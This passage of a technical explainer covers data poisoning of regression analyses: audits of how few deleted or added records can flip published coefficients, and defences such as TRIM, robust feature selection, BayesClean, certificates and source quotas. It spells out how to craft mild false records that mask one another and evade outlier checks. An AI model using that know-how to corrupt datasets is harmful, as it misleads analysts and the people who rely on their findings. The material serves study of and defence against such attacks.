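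The method also works for logistic regression, instrumental variables and other estimators that solve smooth equations. LASSO is not in this group because its penalty has a kink. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same measure to gene activity in single cells and notes that the approximation is most accurate when the deleted subset is small.

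### Published results that depend on a few records

In 2008 Oregon held a lottery to decide which low-income adults could sign up for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A study comparing winners with losers a year later found that winning improved every health measure it examined. Broderick and colleagues audited that study and another that estimated how cash transfers to poor households in Mexico affected those households and their non-poor neighbours.

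| Outcome | Estimate (standard error) | Deletions to lose significance | Deletions to flip the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon: health not poor | 0.029 (0.005) | 101 (0.43%) | 156 (0.67%) |
| Oregon: days without impairment | 0.381 (0.162) | 11 (0.05%) | 74 (0.34%) |
| Mexico: spending of poor households, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
| Mexico: spending of non-poor households, last period | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |

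The first Oregon result has a t-statistic of nearly 6, but deleting 224 records, just under 1%, turns it into a significant effect in the opposite direction. Trimming outliers does not guarantee a robust result. In the Mexican study, the original researchers had already removed non-poor households with very high spending, yet the result for non-poor households lost its significance after three more deletions.

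The most extreme case was a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to loans seemed to lower a household's business profit by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. This estimate wasn't statistically significant, so its sign was already uncertain. Deleting one household changed it to a gain of $0.40, and someone who wanted to show a significant benefit could get one, a gain of $7.03, by deleting only 15.

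### Why a large sample doesn't help

A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The change from deleting the most influential 1% doesn't shrink, because 1% of a larger table is more records. Broderick and colleagues show that the approximation predicts a flipped sign when

$$\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{n}} \le T_\alpha,$$

where $t$ is the t-statistic, based on a standard error that allows for uneven noise, and $T_\alpha$ depends on the share $\alpha$ deleted and on how the influence scores are distributed. If the scores follow a normal distribution, $T$ is about 0.027 for a share of 1%. With 22,000 records, deleting the worst 1% therefore moves a coefficient by about four standard errors. With a million records, it moves it by 27.

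A finding that a feature doesn't matter is especially easy to overturn in a large dataset, because the coefficient has to move by only about two standard errors. On the same assumption, someone who can withhold records from a dataset of a million could make an irrelevant feature significant by leaving out about 600 of them, or 0.06%.

A result can depend on a few records even when the data have no outliers and the model is correct. This happens in simulated data that fit the regression's assumptions perfectly, provided the effect is small compared with the noise.

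### A failed search is not evidence of robustness

If a refit shows that deleting 30 particular records flips a coefficient's sign, then 30 deletions are enough, but the approximation may have missed a set of ten that would also flip it. The approximation, checked by a refit, therefore gives an upper bound on the smallest number of deletions needed. To certify a result as robust, an auditor needs a lower bound, which is a proof that deleting fewer than a given number of records can't flip the sign.

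Some studies have reported an upper bound on the number of records that must be removed to overturn a result as if it were a lower bound. A study of incarceration in the American South, with 504 records, reported that overturning its conclusion would require removing at least 19% of the data. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) shows that removing less than 6% is enough. It also shows that removing about 3% is enough to overturn the conclusion of a study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, which had reported a minimum of 5%.

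Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for ordinary-looking data on which the search methods fail. One of their examples closely resembles a poisoning attack. A thousand records have feature values near 0 and a slope of about −1. Another ten have feature values of about 25 and outcomes of about 15, and they pull the overall slope up to 0.52. Deleting those ten, 1% of the data, returns the slope to −0.99.

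The ten records ranked worst by the influence approximation were a mixture of outliers and ordinary records, and removing them and refitting the line left the slope positive. The ten outliers pull the line so close to themselves that their residuals are small. By the formula above, each contributes only about 0.006 to the slope, so their scores predict a total change of 0.06, but removing all ten changes the slope by 1.5. Calculating the exact effect of deleting each record on its own didn't help either, because the remaining records keep the result in place, as in the larger attack on LASSO. Statisticians call this masking.

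A greedy search succeeded by deleting the single most damaging record, refitting, recalculating every record's effect and repeating. Recalculating helps because once a few outliers are gone, the line moves away from the remaining outliers and their effects grow. The greedy search also succeeded on real data on gene activity in 65,539 mouse cells. It flipped the sign of a coefficient by deleting 172 cells, while both one-pass methods failed even with 656 deletions.

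Huang and colleagues recommend the greedy search that recalculates exact effects, which was the only method that never failed in their tests. On 75,000 simulated records with 50 features, it took 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the influence approximation. They studied data with no adversary, though, and they agree that adversarial data can defeat the search. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) started with a regression whose sign survives the removal of any 158 records, then slightly altered one feature so that a small set of deletions could change the result. The influence approximation and the greedy search both found only much larger sets. An auditor worried about poisoning can't rule out data like these, which makes the lower bound more important.

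### Algorithms that prove a lower bound

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, allow the auditor to delete fractions of records, so each record has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. Coefficients $\beta$ are a least-squares solution for the weighted data if

$$\sum_i w_i\, x_i\,(x_i'\beta - y_i) = 0.$$

This is hard to solve when both the weights and the coefficients are unknown. But if the auditor fixes the coefficients, with the audited one set to zero, the equations are linear in the weights, and a linear program can find the smallest total deletion. One algorithm repeats this for a grid of possible coefficients.

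The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features $d$. They also give an exact algorithm, whose running time is $n$ to a power that grows with $d^3$. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, any exact algorithm needs an exponent that grows at least in proportion to $d$. In practice the methods work for two or three features. In regressions on every pair of features in a dataset of Boston house prices, the methods estimated the minimum to within a factor of two in most cases. Some conclusions still held after half the data was deleted.

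Freund and Hopkins found a fast exact method for regressions on a single yes/no feature, such as a comparison of a treated and an untreated group. The $k$ deletions that most lower the treated group's advantage are always the highest outcomes among the treated and the lowest among the untreated, so the algorithm tries every way of dividing the $k$ deletions between the two groups. It can handle millions of records, and it gave exact answers for all seven trials of small loans that Broderick and colleagues had audited. A similar method works for before-and-after comparisons of two groups.

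For other regressions they used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that searches for the best deletions while narrowing the gap between an upper and a lower bound. It solved 94% of the Boston regressions to within 1%, but with more than two or three features it often produced no useful lower bound. For the incarceration and growth studies, it found small deletion sets but couldn't rule out that deleting a single record was enough.

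Rubinstein and Hopkins were the first to get useful lower bounds for regressions with four or more features on real data. They split the effect of deleting a set of records exactly into two parts. The first is the sum of the records' influence scores, whose maximum can be found by sorting. The second is the correction for the change in $A$. Its exact maximum would take too long to compute, so they prove an upper bound on it by multiplying the worst cases of three simpler quantities. If the first part's maximum plus the second part's upper bound is too small to flip the sign, no set of that size can flip it.

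The ceiling becomes useless when the table has categories, such as regions coded as yes/no columns. Deleting everyone in a small region leaves only zeros in its column, and least squares no longer has a unique solution. A second algorithm, OHARE, therefore first subtracts each category's averages, then finds the worst way to divide the deletions among the categories. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of records, and the authors report that one processor core with 64 gigabytes of memory can handle 30,000 records and 1,000 features.

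The table gives six of the 14 regressions they audited. They reran the searches and got slightly smaller sets than Broderick and colleagues did.

| Regression | Records | Features | Smallest set found that flips the sign | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures of dictatorships | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 |
| Mexico, non-poor, first period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Mexico, non-poor, last period | 4,191 | 18 | 26 | 20 |
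| Mexico, poor, last period | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon, health not poor | 23,361 | 18 | 149 | 40 |
| Oregon, days without impairment | 21,881 | 18 | 72 | 21 |

The bounds are equal in the second row, so the answer is exactly five records. In the other rows they differ by up to a factor of nearly four. These bounds are for the sign, and the experiments don't certify significance. Rubinstein and Hopkins leave logistic regression and LASSO to future work.

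A proven minimum can also rule out some past poisoning as the cause of a result. If flipping a sign takes at least 20 deletions, an attacker who added fewer than 20 records can't have created that sign, because deleting those records would restore the clean data. (In the dog-owner survey, the minimum of 77 is just below the 80 records that the attacker planted.) An upper bound doesn't support this conclusion, and a lower bound doesn't either if the attacker edited or withheld records instead of adding them.

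### Auditing by addition

A deletion audit is less useful for someone who is about to accept data from others, because it covers only the records already in the table. In the clean 100-record example, adding one record, (0, 5, 10), makes the irrelevant feature significant. Getting the same result by deletion would require removing about eight records, if the features and the noise are normally distributed. To measure exposure to future poisoning, an auditor has to consider which records an attacker could add.

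Kwangho Kim does this in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (July 2026), for studies that estimate the effect of a treatment without assigning it at random. People who choose to quit smoking, for example, may differ from those who don't in age, health and habits. The estimator in question, augmented inverse-probability weighting, corrects for such differences with two kinds of fitted model. One predicts each person's outcome with the treatment, $\mu_1$, and without it, $\mu_0$. The other predicts the probability $e$ that the person gets the treatment. Each record then has a score,

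$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 + \frac{a}{e}\,(y - \mu_1) - \frac{1-a}{1-e}\,(y - \mu_0),$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $a$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for others. The estimated effect is the average score.

The first part of each person's score is their predicted effect. The second part corrects the prediction using the person's actual outcome, and gives more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely, since they represent many similar people who didn't get it. The estimator is considered robust because its estimate approaches the truth in large samples if either the outcome model or the treatment model is right. But an attacker can exploit the weights. If a false record describes a treated person whose probability of treatment was 2%, with an outcome 2 units below the prediction, its weight is 50 and its score is about −100. With 1,500 records and an estimated effect of 0.5, eight such records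 are enough to make the estimate negative if the models stay fixed.

### The catalogue, the caps and the scan

The analyst first lists candidate records that would pass the study's checks. In Kim's experiments, each real person's profile provides four candidates, which are either treated or untreated and have an unusually low or high outcome for that group. The analyst then limits how many records may come from one profile, one contributor, one site and the whole network. She should settle the list and the limits before seeing which candidates do the most damage, because the answer depends on these choices.

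If the fitted models don't change, adding $k$ records moves the estimate $\hat\tau$ by

$$\frac{1}{n+k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\text{score}_j - \hat\tau\right).$$

Each candidate contributes a fixed amount, called its gain, whatever else the attacker adds. For an audit of downward movement, the gain has the opposite sign. The audit sorts the candidates by gain and goes down the list, accepting each one that doesn't break a cap. Kim proves that, for every $k$, the first $k$ accepted records are the most damaging $k$ records the caps allow.

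Unlike many greedy methods, this one is exact, because the caps are nested, with each profile belonging to one contributor and each contributor to one site. Suppose a supposedly better set leaves out the scan's first choice. If adding that choice would break a cap, the set must contain another record from the same full group, and swapping the two can't reduce the total gain. Repeating such swaps turns the proposed set into the scan's set.

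The argument fails when groups overlap without being nested. Suppose the caps allow one record per site and one per week. Record A (site 1, week 1) has a gain of 10, and records B (site 1, week 2) and C (site 2, week 1) have gains of 9 each. The scan takes A and must then reject B and C, which together would gain 18.

The scan also gives a critical budget, the smallest number of added records that moves the estimate past a threshold the analyst chose in advance. For a positive effect, the threshold might be zero or the point where the confidence interval first includes zero. Calculating the second threshold keeps the standard error fixed, although added records would change it.

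### When the analyst refits the models

An analyst who receives new records refits all the models, which partly offsets the attack. A false treated record in a region where treatment is rare makes treatment look less rare there, so the weights fall. The outcome model also shifts towards the false outcome. Kim therefore adds a second term to each candidate's gain, an estimate of how the record would change the result by changing the models. In 337 tests with one added record, this lowered the typical prediction error by 30%. The gain is still an approximation for small changes, so the last step is to add the chosen records and rerun the whole analysis.

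In a small example, two sites contribute data, the true effect is 0.5, and people with low values of a background variable rarely get the treatment. The caps allow one record per profile, two per contributor, three per site and five in total. With fixed models, the estimated effect turns negative after two added records, and the approximation with the second term gives the same number. In the full reanalysis, the estimate stays positive until the fourth. The critical budget calculated with fixed models is therefore half the number of records this attack needs.

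Kim also proves an upper bound on how far the estimate can move after refitting, for a version of the estimator with limited weights. None of 750 simulated attacks exceeded the bound, but it was typically more than 10,000 times the actual movement, so it can't certify much in practice.

### Results in simulations and real data

The main simulations used 1,500 records and a true effect of 0.5. The attacker added 15 records, and Kim refitted the models each time. The estimate typically fell by 0.11 when treated and untreated people had similar backgrounds, by 0.41 when their backgrounds differed moderately, and by 1.76 when they differed greatly. Adding 15 random plausible records barely changed the estimate.

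When the attacker added only 0.5%, repeating the worst record worked slightly better than spreading the attack over different profiles. At 5%, spreading moved the estimate by 0.51 and repetition moved it by 0.25, because refitting absorbs copies of one record more easily. A check for duplicates would therefore stop only repetition, the weaker attack at 5%.

Capping the number of records from each source protected the result much less when the models were refitted than when they were held fixed. In a simulated network of eight sites with 20 contributors each, the attacker could add 80 false records to 1,600. Limiting the attacker to one record per contributor, four per site and 32 overall reduced the shift in the result by 60% with fixed models, but by only about 10%, from 0.61 to 0.55, after refitting. The caps still stopped any site from supplying more than an eighth of the false records,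 so an attacker would have to compromise many more sources.

On ten versions of a public benchmark that combines real background data with simulated outcomes for 4,802 people, adding 1% false records lowered the estimate by a median of 0.42, and adding 2% lowered it by 0.65. In the last test, on a real study of 1,566 people, quitting smoking raised weight gain over ten years by an estimated 3.40 kg, with a standard error of 0.44. Adding sixteen false records could lower this estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors. Adding 5%, or about 78 records, lowered the estimate to 0.04 kg but didn't make it negative.

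Limiting the weights to 5 reduced how far 16 records moved the estimate, but only to between 1.1 and 1.2 kg. A limit of 3 worked much better in the simulation with large differences between the groups, where it cut the typical error under attack from 1.37 to 0.22. But the outcome model in that simulation was correct, and limiting the weights can bias the estimate when that model is wrong.

### Fragile results can be true, and sturdy ones false

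A result may depend on a few records because the effect is concentrated in a few cases. If a drug cures one patient in 200 and does nothing for the others, deleting the cured patients' records will hide a real benefit. Broderick and colleagues advise readers to be more careful about applying fragile results to other populations, rather than discard them.

An audit also does not identify the false records. In the dog-owner survey, 40 of the 415 records of owners who support the policy are false, but all 415 have the same influence on the result. The audit would have given the same numbers if every respondent had been real.

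A larger attack can even make a false result look more robust. Suppose the attacker adds 300 false respondents of the same two kinds to the survey instead of 80. The difference grows to 17 points, and reversing it takes 258 deletions, or 14% of the records. An analyst who worries only about results that depend on 1% of the data would not be concerned by this result. Kim's audit wouldn't expose the attack either, since its starting estimate, fitted models and catalogue all come from the data as received.

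## Defences and what each can promise

An audit shows how exposed a result is, but it doesn't remove false records. Defences are designed to find those records or limit their effect. Most published defences protect a model's predictions, and they can do that fairly well while leaving a false coefficient in place.

### Outlier checks and masking

Most analysts start with leverage and residuals. A record with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. To correct for this, analysts standardise each residual by dividing it by $s\sqrt{1-h}$, where $s$ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise and $h$ is the record's leverage. A standardised residual beyond about ±3 is suspicious, and so is a leverage more than two or three times the average.

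The table applies these checks to the example with 100 clean records, where the average leverage is about 0.02.

| Added records $(x_1, x_2, y)$ | Leverage of each | Residual | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: (0, 5, 10) | 0.20 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| One: (0, 20, 10) | 0.80 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Ten: (0, 5, 10) | 0.07 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Ten: (0, 2, 2) | 0.03 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The single record (0, 5, 10) fails both checks, and so does (0, 20, 10), even though its raw residual is only 2. The ten mild records pass, and about one clean record in six has a larger standardised residual than they do. A check for duplicates would find the ten because they are identical, but it would miss ten records that differed slightly.

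The third row is an example of masking, in which outliers hide one another. One copy of (0, 5, 10) has a standardised residual of 6.7, but ten copies have only 1.6 each. Together they pull the second coefficient up to 1.43, so the model predicts 7.1 for them instead of 2. They also raise the noise estimate from 1.34 to 1.89, which makes every residual look smaller. About ten of the clean records now fit worse than the false ones do, so an analyst who deleted the worst-fitting records would start with genuine data. (Leverage still gives these copies away, at four times the average.)

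As with LASSO, deleting one record at a time doesn't help against the mild records, because removing one lowers the coefficient only from 0.29 to 0.26.

### Trimming the records that fit worst

Robust regression methods are designed to fit most of the data well and ignore the rest. Huber regression, from the 1960s, penalises small residuals by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, so an extreme outcome has less influence on the fit. It doesn't help against the mild records because, at a common setting, the penalty switches from squared to proportional at 1.35 noise standard deviations, and these records lie at 1.32, so they keep their full weight.

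TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues designed specifically against poisoning, discards records altogether. The analyst has to tell it how many records are false. If there are $n$ clean records and $p$ false ones, it works as follows:

1. Pick $n$ of the $n+p$ records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all $n+p$ records under that model.
3. Keep the $n$ records with the smallest residuals and refit.
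4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

TRIM always stops, usually after a few dozen rounds at most. In the 2018 tests on warfarin, loan and house-price data, the prediction error of ridge regression and LASSO with TRIM was within 1% of the error without poisoning. Huber regression did much worse, and on the house data its error was more than three times that of an undefended ridge model.

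The attacks in those tests aimed to raise the prediction error as much as possible, and records that do this tend to lie far from the clean fit, unlike the ten mild records. Suppose the features and the noise follow normal distributions, and TRIM is given the exact number of false records, ten of the 110. It then keeps all the false records and discards ten clean ones, mostly those that are evidence against the false coefficient. The defence therefore makes the analysis worse, raising the coefficient from 0.29 to about 0.42 and its t-statistic from 3.1 to about 5.

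A better search wouldn't fix this, because the wrong answer scores better on TRIM's criterion, the sum of squared residuals. That sum is about 79 with its actual choice and would be 98 if TRIM had removed the ten false records.

Jagielski and colleagues do prove a guarantee for TRIM, without any assumption about the data or the attack. Let $\alpha = p/n$. If the procedure finds the best possible subset, which it may not, then there are at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean records on which the mean squared error is at most

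$$\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) \times \text{the loss of the clean model}.$$

With one false record for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25. The guarantee covers only predictions, and only for some of the clean records. It holds in the example above, where TRIM's model has a false coefficient but still fits 90 clean records very well.

Even a guarantee for all the clean records would constrain coefficients only weakly when features are correlated. If the two features in the example had a correlation of 0.95, moving an amount $\delta$ of coefficient from the real feature to the irrelevant one would add only $0.1\delta^2$ to the error. A 1% rise in the error would therefore allow a shift of 0.31. The 11% rise that the theorem permits with ten false records would allow a shift of more than 1, which is more than half of the real feature's coefficient.

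### A limit on every robust method

Other robust regression methods bound the error in the coefficients themselves if the share of bad records stays below some limit. Jagielski and colleagues object that the guarantees they reviewed depend on assumptions that real data rarely meet, such as that no feature has heavy tails or that the feature table reduces to a few underlying dimensions.

Even under ideal assumptions, no method can guarantee an error below a certain size. For example, two populations might have normally distributed features and noise, with a coefficient on the second feature of 0 in one and 0.31 in the other. Their distributions of records overlap by about 90%. If one record in 11 may be false, an attacker in the first population can add the kinds of record that are more common in the second, and an attacker in the second can do the reverse. The two poisoned datasets then look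 the same, so any method must give the same answer for both and be wrong by at least 0.15 in at least one of them.

For a standardised feature that is uncorrelated with the others, the largest difference that an attacker can hide in this way is about

$$\delta \approx \frac{\pi m}{n}$$

noise standard deviations, where $m$ is the number of false records and $n$ the number of clean ones. If the feature has a correlation $r$ with another, the limit is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95.

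The limit depends on the share of false records, so a larger dataset doesn't reduce it, as with deletions. With 10,000 clean records and 100 false ones, the limit is 0.031, or about three standard errors. So in a large dataset, a robust method can guarantee that a large coefficient is roughly right, but not that a small, statistically significant one is real.

### Robust selection of features

An attacker gets LASSO to select a feature by raising its inner product with the residuals, so a natural defence is to leave the largest terms out of that sum. In the 100-record example, each record (0, 2, 2) adds a term of 4. Feature values and residuals of 2 are both ordinary, but a product of 4 is rare, and on average fewer than one of the clean records has a larger one. Dropping the ten largest terms removes nearly all the false ones and lowers the inner product from 40 to well below the threshold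 of 20. This works where TRIM fails because it filters terms by the quantity that the attacker has to change.

The same rule also trims real features. The ten largest terms make up more than 40% of the real feature's inner product with the outcome. That feature is strong enough to remain without those terms, but a weaker one might drop out.

Theory in this area often addresses which features get selected, which is what an analyst reading a LASSO model wants to know, but its guarantees depend heavily on their assumptions. Jagielski and colleagues tested an earlier method that selects features with an outlier-resistant inner product. Its guarantee requires uncorrelated features with equal variances. They could equalise the variances in their real datasets but had no robust way to remove the correlations. The method's performance on these datasets varied widely, and at worst its prediction error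 was 63,087 times that of a model with no defence.

### Are these attacks easy to defeat?

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* argued in 2018 that simple outlier detection easily defeats poisoning of feature selection. The researchers replicated Xiao and colleagues' attack on LASSO using data on spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. For each dataset, they mixed two poisoning records with 40 genuine ones and scored all 42 with four standard outlier detectors. Three of the detectors gave the two poisoning records the highest scores every time.

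The attack was easy to spot because nothing in its objective discouraged extreme values. Its records moved outwards to the edge of the allowed range, which the attacker had set arbitrarily. When the researchers modified the attack to take detection into account, its records in most cases no longer got the highest scores, and they often scored well below many genuine ones.

Outlier detection still reduced the damage by forcing the attacker to use weaker records. In a test on artificial data with 50 clean records, one unrestricted poisoning record cut a LASSO classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender rejected any record too far from its nearest neighbour, the strongest record that could pass cut accuracy only to about 94%, so the check removed about three quarters of the damage from a single record. An attacker who can add many records may be able to make up the difference.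 A strict check also rejects honest records when the population changes.

Later work has been less encouraging, because the two standard detectors that Artelt and colleagues tried did worse than random guessing. The 2018 experiments measured outlier scores and accuracy, so they don't show whether a check would stop an attacker from getting one chosen feature selected.

### Attacks designed to avoid detection

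In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published a broader test of existing defences against poisoning tuned to evade them. They used linear regression on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliances, and small neural networks on two of them. False records made up to 45% of the training data. The defences included TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for groups of records that push the model in the same unusual direction.

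These defences often protected poorly. When the attacker put the most weight on avoiding detection, the model's prediction error was larger with most of the defences than with none. TRIM also failed in a simpler illustration, where the false records only stayed within a limited range, because it rejected several genuine records and none of the false ones.

Part of this may reflect how the defences were set up. Because the researchers tested high poisoning rates, they set the defences that need a fixed rejection rate to reject 40% of the records throughout. When only 5% of the records are false, that discards a lot of good data for little benefit. The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage, so there was little for a defence to repair. Still, a real analyst doesn't know the share of false records either, and has to guess.

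The paper attributes the failures to a kind of masking. Filters based on residuals rely on false records fitting the model worse than genuine ones. Once there are enough false records, the model moves so far towards them that the genuine ones fit worse. In one artificial example, this happened to TRIM when about 24% of the records were false, even though it had been given the exact number of false records.

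### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose an alternative, BayesClean, which needs neither the number of false records nor a trusted dataset. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible outcomes for each record instead of a single prediction. The variance of that range is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \text{noise variance} + x'\Sigma x,$$

where $x$ holds the record's features and $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The method estimates the noise variance from the data, so when false records disagree with genuine ones, the ranges get wider.

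BayesClean accepts a record whose outcome is within 0.5 standard deviations of the prediction, flags it for inspection between 0.5 and 1.5, and rejects it beyond 1.5. In the experiments, the researchers rejected the flagged records too. The published formula compares the absolute values of outcomes and predictions, which isn't quite the same as the distance between them.

BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there were few false records, and did better than most when more than 20% to 30% of the data were false. In the artificial example where TRIM failed at about 24% false records, BayesClean still worked at 30%. DUTI, which uses a small trusted dataset, also did well except on the Boston data, where the trusted set had only eight records.

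These results all concern prediction error, and the 100-record example suggests that they may not carry over to coefficients. The ten mild records are about 1.3 standard deviations from their predictions, so the cut-off at 0.5 removes all of them, along with about 60 clean records. Yet the false coefficient falls only from 0.29 to about 0.26, because the remaining clean records are the ones closest to the poisoned model's predictions, and a new fit to them mostly reproduces that model. Their residuals are also artificially small, so the t-statistic rises from 3.1 to about 5.

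If the analyst rejects only records beyond 1.5, this removes about 12 clean records but none of the false ones, and the coefficient rises to about 0.40. Any filter that selects records by how well they fit a poisoned model has this problem, and can preserve the conclusion even if it finds every false record.

### Certificates from many small models

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a stated result. One way to get one is to split the data into groups, fit a model to each group, and combine the models so that a few bad ones can't distort the result.

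*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) applies this to regression by taking the median of the models' predictions. A record's group must depend only on that record, so that adding one record can't change the others' groups. Each false record then affects only one model. Suppose 80 of 101 models predict a warfarin dose below 5 mg. The median stays below 5 mg as long as at least 51 do, so an attacker would have to corrupt at least 30 models, which takes at least 30 records. The guarantee therefore holds for up to 29 added or deleted records, however extreme they are.

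This defence certifies one prediction for one patient, and it gives almost no protection when the models are evenly divided on that patient. The paper also covers overlapping groups, where one record can affect several models, and a version based on the nearest neighbours of the case.

The same idea works for regression coefficients. Suppose an analyst splits 10,000 records into 101 groups of about 99, fits a regression to each, and takes the median of the 101 estimates for one standardised feature. Without an attack, the median's standard error is about 0.0125, compared with 0.010 for ordinary least squares, so using the median loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the data. Ten false records can corrupt at most ten groups. At worst, this moves the median from the 51st estimate to the 61st, a shift of about 0.025. A single extreme record can move the ordinary least squares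 coefficient much further.

A shift of 0.025 is still two standard errors, so ten false records could make an irrelevant feature borderline significant. With 51 false records, the guarantee no longer holds. The method is of little use on small datasets, because splitting 100 records into 11 groups leaves only nine records for each regression.

### Certificates for a single model

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies an ordinary model without splitting the data. It applies to models trained by gradient descent, which starts from some initial coefficients and improves them in small steps. The method keeps a lower and an upper bound for each coefficient instead of a single value. At each step, it calculates how far the worst allowed changes to the data could move every coefficient, and widens the bounds to match. After the last step, the bounds contain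 every model that an attack within the budget could have produced.

In a linear model, this bounds the coefficients directly. If both bounds for a feature are above zero, no allowed attack can reverse the sign of its coefficient. The budget is the number of records that the attacker may alter within limits, remove, or replace. If an analyst suspects that someone has added up to 20 false records, the relevant budget is the removal of 20. Removing the false records would restore the clean data, so the bounds must contain the coefficients that the clean data would have given.

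The certificate assumes that the starting values, the order of the records and the training settings stay the same. Computing it doesn't change the trained model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues report that the training-time overhead is typically less than twofold. In an earlier version, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), certified training took 0.25 seconds per step on household electricity data, compared with 0.12 for ordinary training. On one set of medical images, it took nearly ten times as long as ordinary training.

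The main difficulty is that the bounds can be too wide to be useful. The method assumes the worst for every coefficient at once, although the records that do the most damage to one coefficient usually aren't the worst for another. The bounds also widen as training goes on. In a regression with one feature, where each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, a disturbance from early in training shrinks to 12% of its original size after 20 steps. But the calculation combines the highest possible coefficient with the gradient for the lowest, so the gap between the bounds grows by a tenth per step, to nearly seven times its original size over the same 20 steps.

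Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches of records per step or fewer passes through the data. These requirements can reduce accuracy because an analyst may have to stop training before the model fits well.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, give an exact bound on the damage an attacker can do. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem, and a solver searches for the worst possible attack. If the solver finishes, it returns an actual attack and a proof that no attack within the budget does more damage. So far this has worked only for small linear models, because it takes a lot of computation and the problem grows with every training step. The method covers attacks that alter or replace existing records.

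### Controls on where records come from

None of these methods uses information about where the records came from. An analyst who knows who supplied each record can look for bad sources instead of individual bad records.

Digital signatures tie each record to a source, which other controls depend on. They don't guarantee that a record is true, since a dishonest hospital can sign records of invented patients.

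One such control is a quota for each source. Under the limit derived above, a source that supplies 2% of the records can hide a difference of about 0.06 noise standard deviations in a coefficient. In a study of 10,000 records, that is more than six standard errors. A quota therefore prevents one source from creating a large effect, but the source can still create a statistically significant one. This fits Kim's simulations, where caps on sources barely reduced the damage after refitting.

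Refitting the model without each source in turn works better when the false records come from one source. Suppose the 110 records in the example come from 11 clinics with ten records each, and one clinic sent all the false ones. When the analyst leaves out an honest clinic, the false coefficient stays within about 0.02 of its original value of around 0.31. When she leaves out the dishonest one, she removes all the false records together, so they can't mask one another and the coefficient drops to 0.

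This check fails if the attacker controls one record in each of ten clinics. Leaving out any clinic then removes only one false record, and the coefficient hardly changes. A large drop doesn't prove fraud either, because a clinic may have unusual patients.

When the sources are large, the analyst can also fit a separate regression to each and take the median coefficient. This applies the certificate from many small models, with each source as a group. One bad source can corrupt only one estimate, however many records it sends. With 11 hospitals of 1,000 patients each, one dishonest hospital can typically move the median coefficient of a standardised feature by about 0.007, compared with a standard error of about 0.012.

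### Data-NoMAD and changes after collection

*Data-NoMAD* (Gordon, Samii and Su, 2025) deals with a different weak point, the period between the end of a survey and the publication of its data. In its made-up example, researchers show 100 people either a negative political advertisement or a neutral one and ask whether they intend to vote. Of the 48 people who see the neutral advertisement, 32 say yes, compared with 40 of the 52 who see the negative one. The difference of ten percentage points has a p-value of 0.26.

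The researchers then invent nine rows. Four represent people who saw the neutral advertisement and don't intend to vote, and five represent people who saw the negative one and do. The difference grows to 17 points and the p-value falls to 0.047. Changing four real answers would also have lowered the p-value to 0.047, and deleting seven rows that weakened the result would have lowered it to 0.038.

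Data-NoMAD detects such changes with a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short code. Any change to the data gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the code. The tool downloads the raw data directly from the survey platform, calculates one code per column and stores only the codes. Anyone can later upload the published file, and the tool lists every added, deleted or altered column.

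The nine invented rows would change every column. Separate codes for each column also let honest researchers delete names and addresses without affecting the rest. If they have good reasons to exclude some respondents, they exclude them in a published script that starts from the original file.

Data-NoMAD can't detect what happened before it downloaded the data. Gordon and colleagues say the biggest gap is that both platforms it supports, Qualtrics and SurveyCTO, let an administrator permanently delete responses without leaving a log. If nine bots had filled in the survey, their answers would also be part of the original file, and every code would match. An optional column of scrambled internet addresses reveals repeated responses from the same address, but not responses from nine different ones. The tool therefore protects much better against dishonest researchers than against dishonest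 respondents.

### A procedure for the analyst

An analyst who has to rank features using other people's data could combine these methods in the following order:

1. **Record the source of every row, set quotas and save a hash of the raw file before looking at any results.** Quotas force an attacker to compromise more sources, as Kim's simulations showed, and the hash lets others detect later changes, such as the nine invented rows.
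2. **Check ranges, leverage, standardised residuals and near-duplicates.** These checks catch crude attacks like the single record (0, 5, 10), and in the 2018 experiment a simple distance check removed most of the damage from one record. The ten mild records show why passing them proves little.
3. **Refit the model without each source in turn.** In the example with 11 clinics, this exposes a group of false records that every check on individual records misses.
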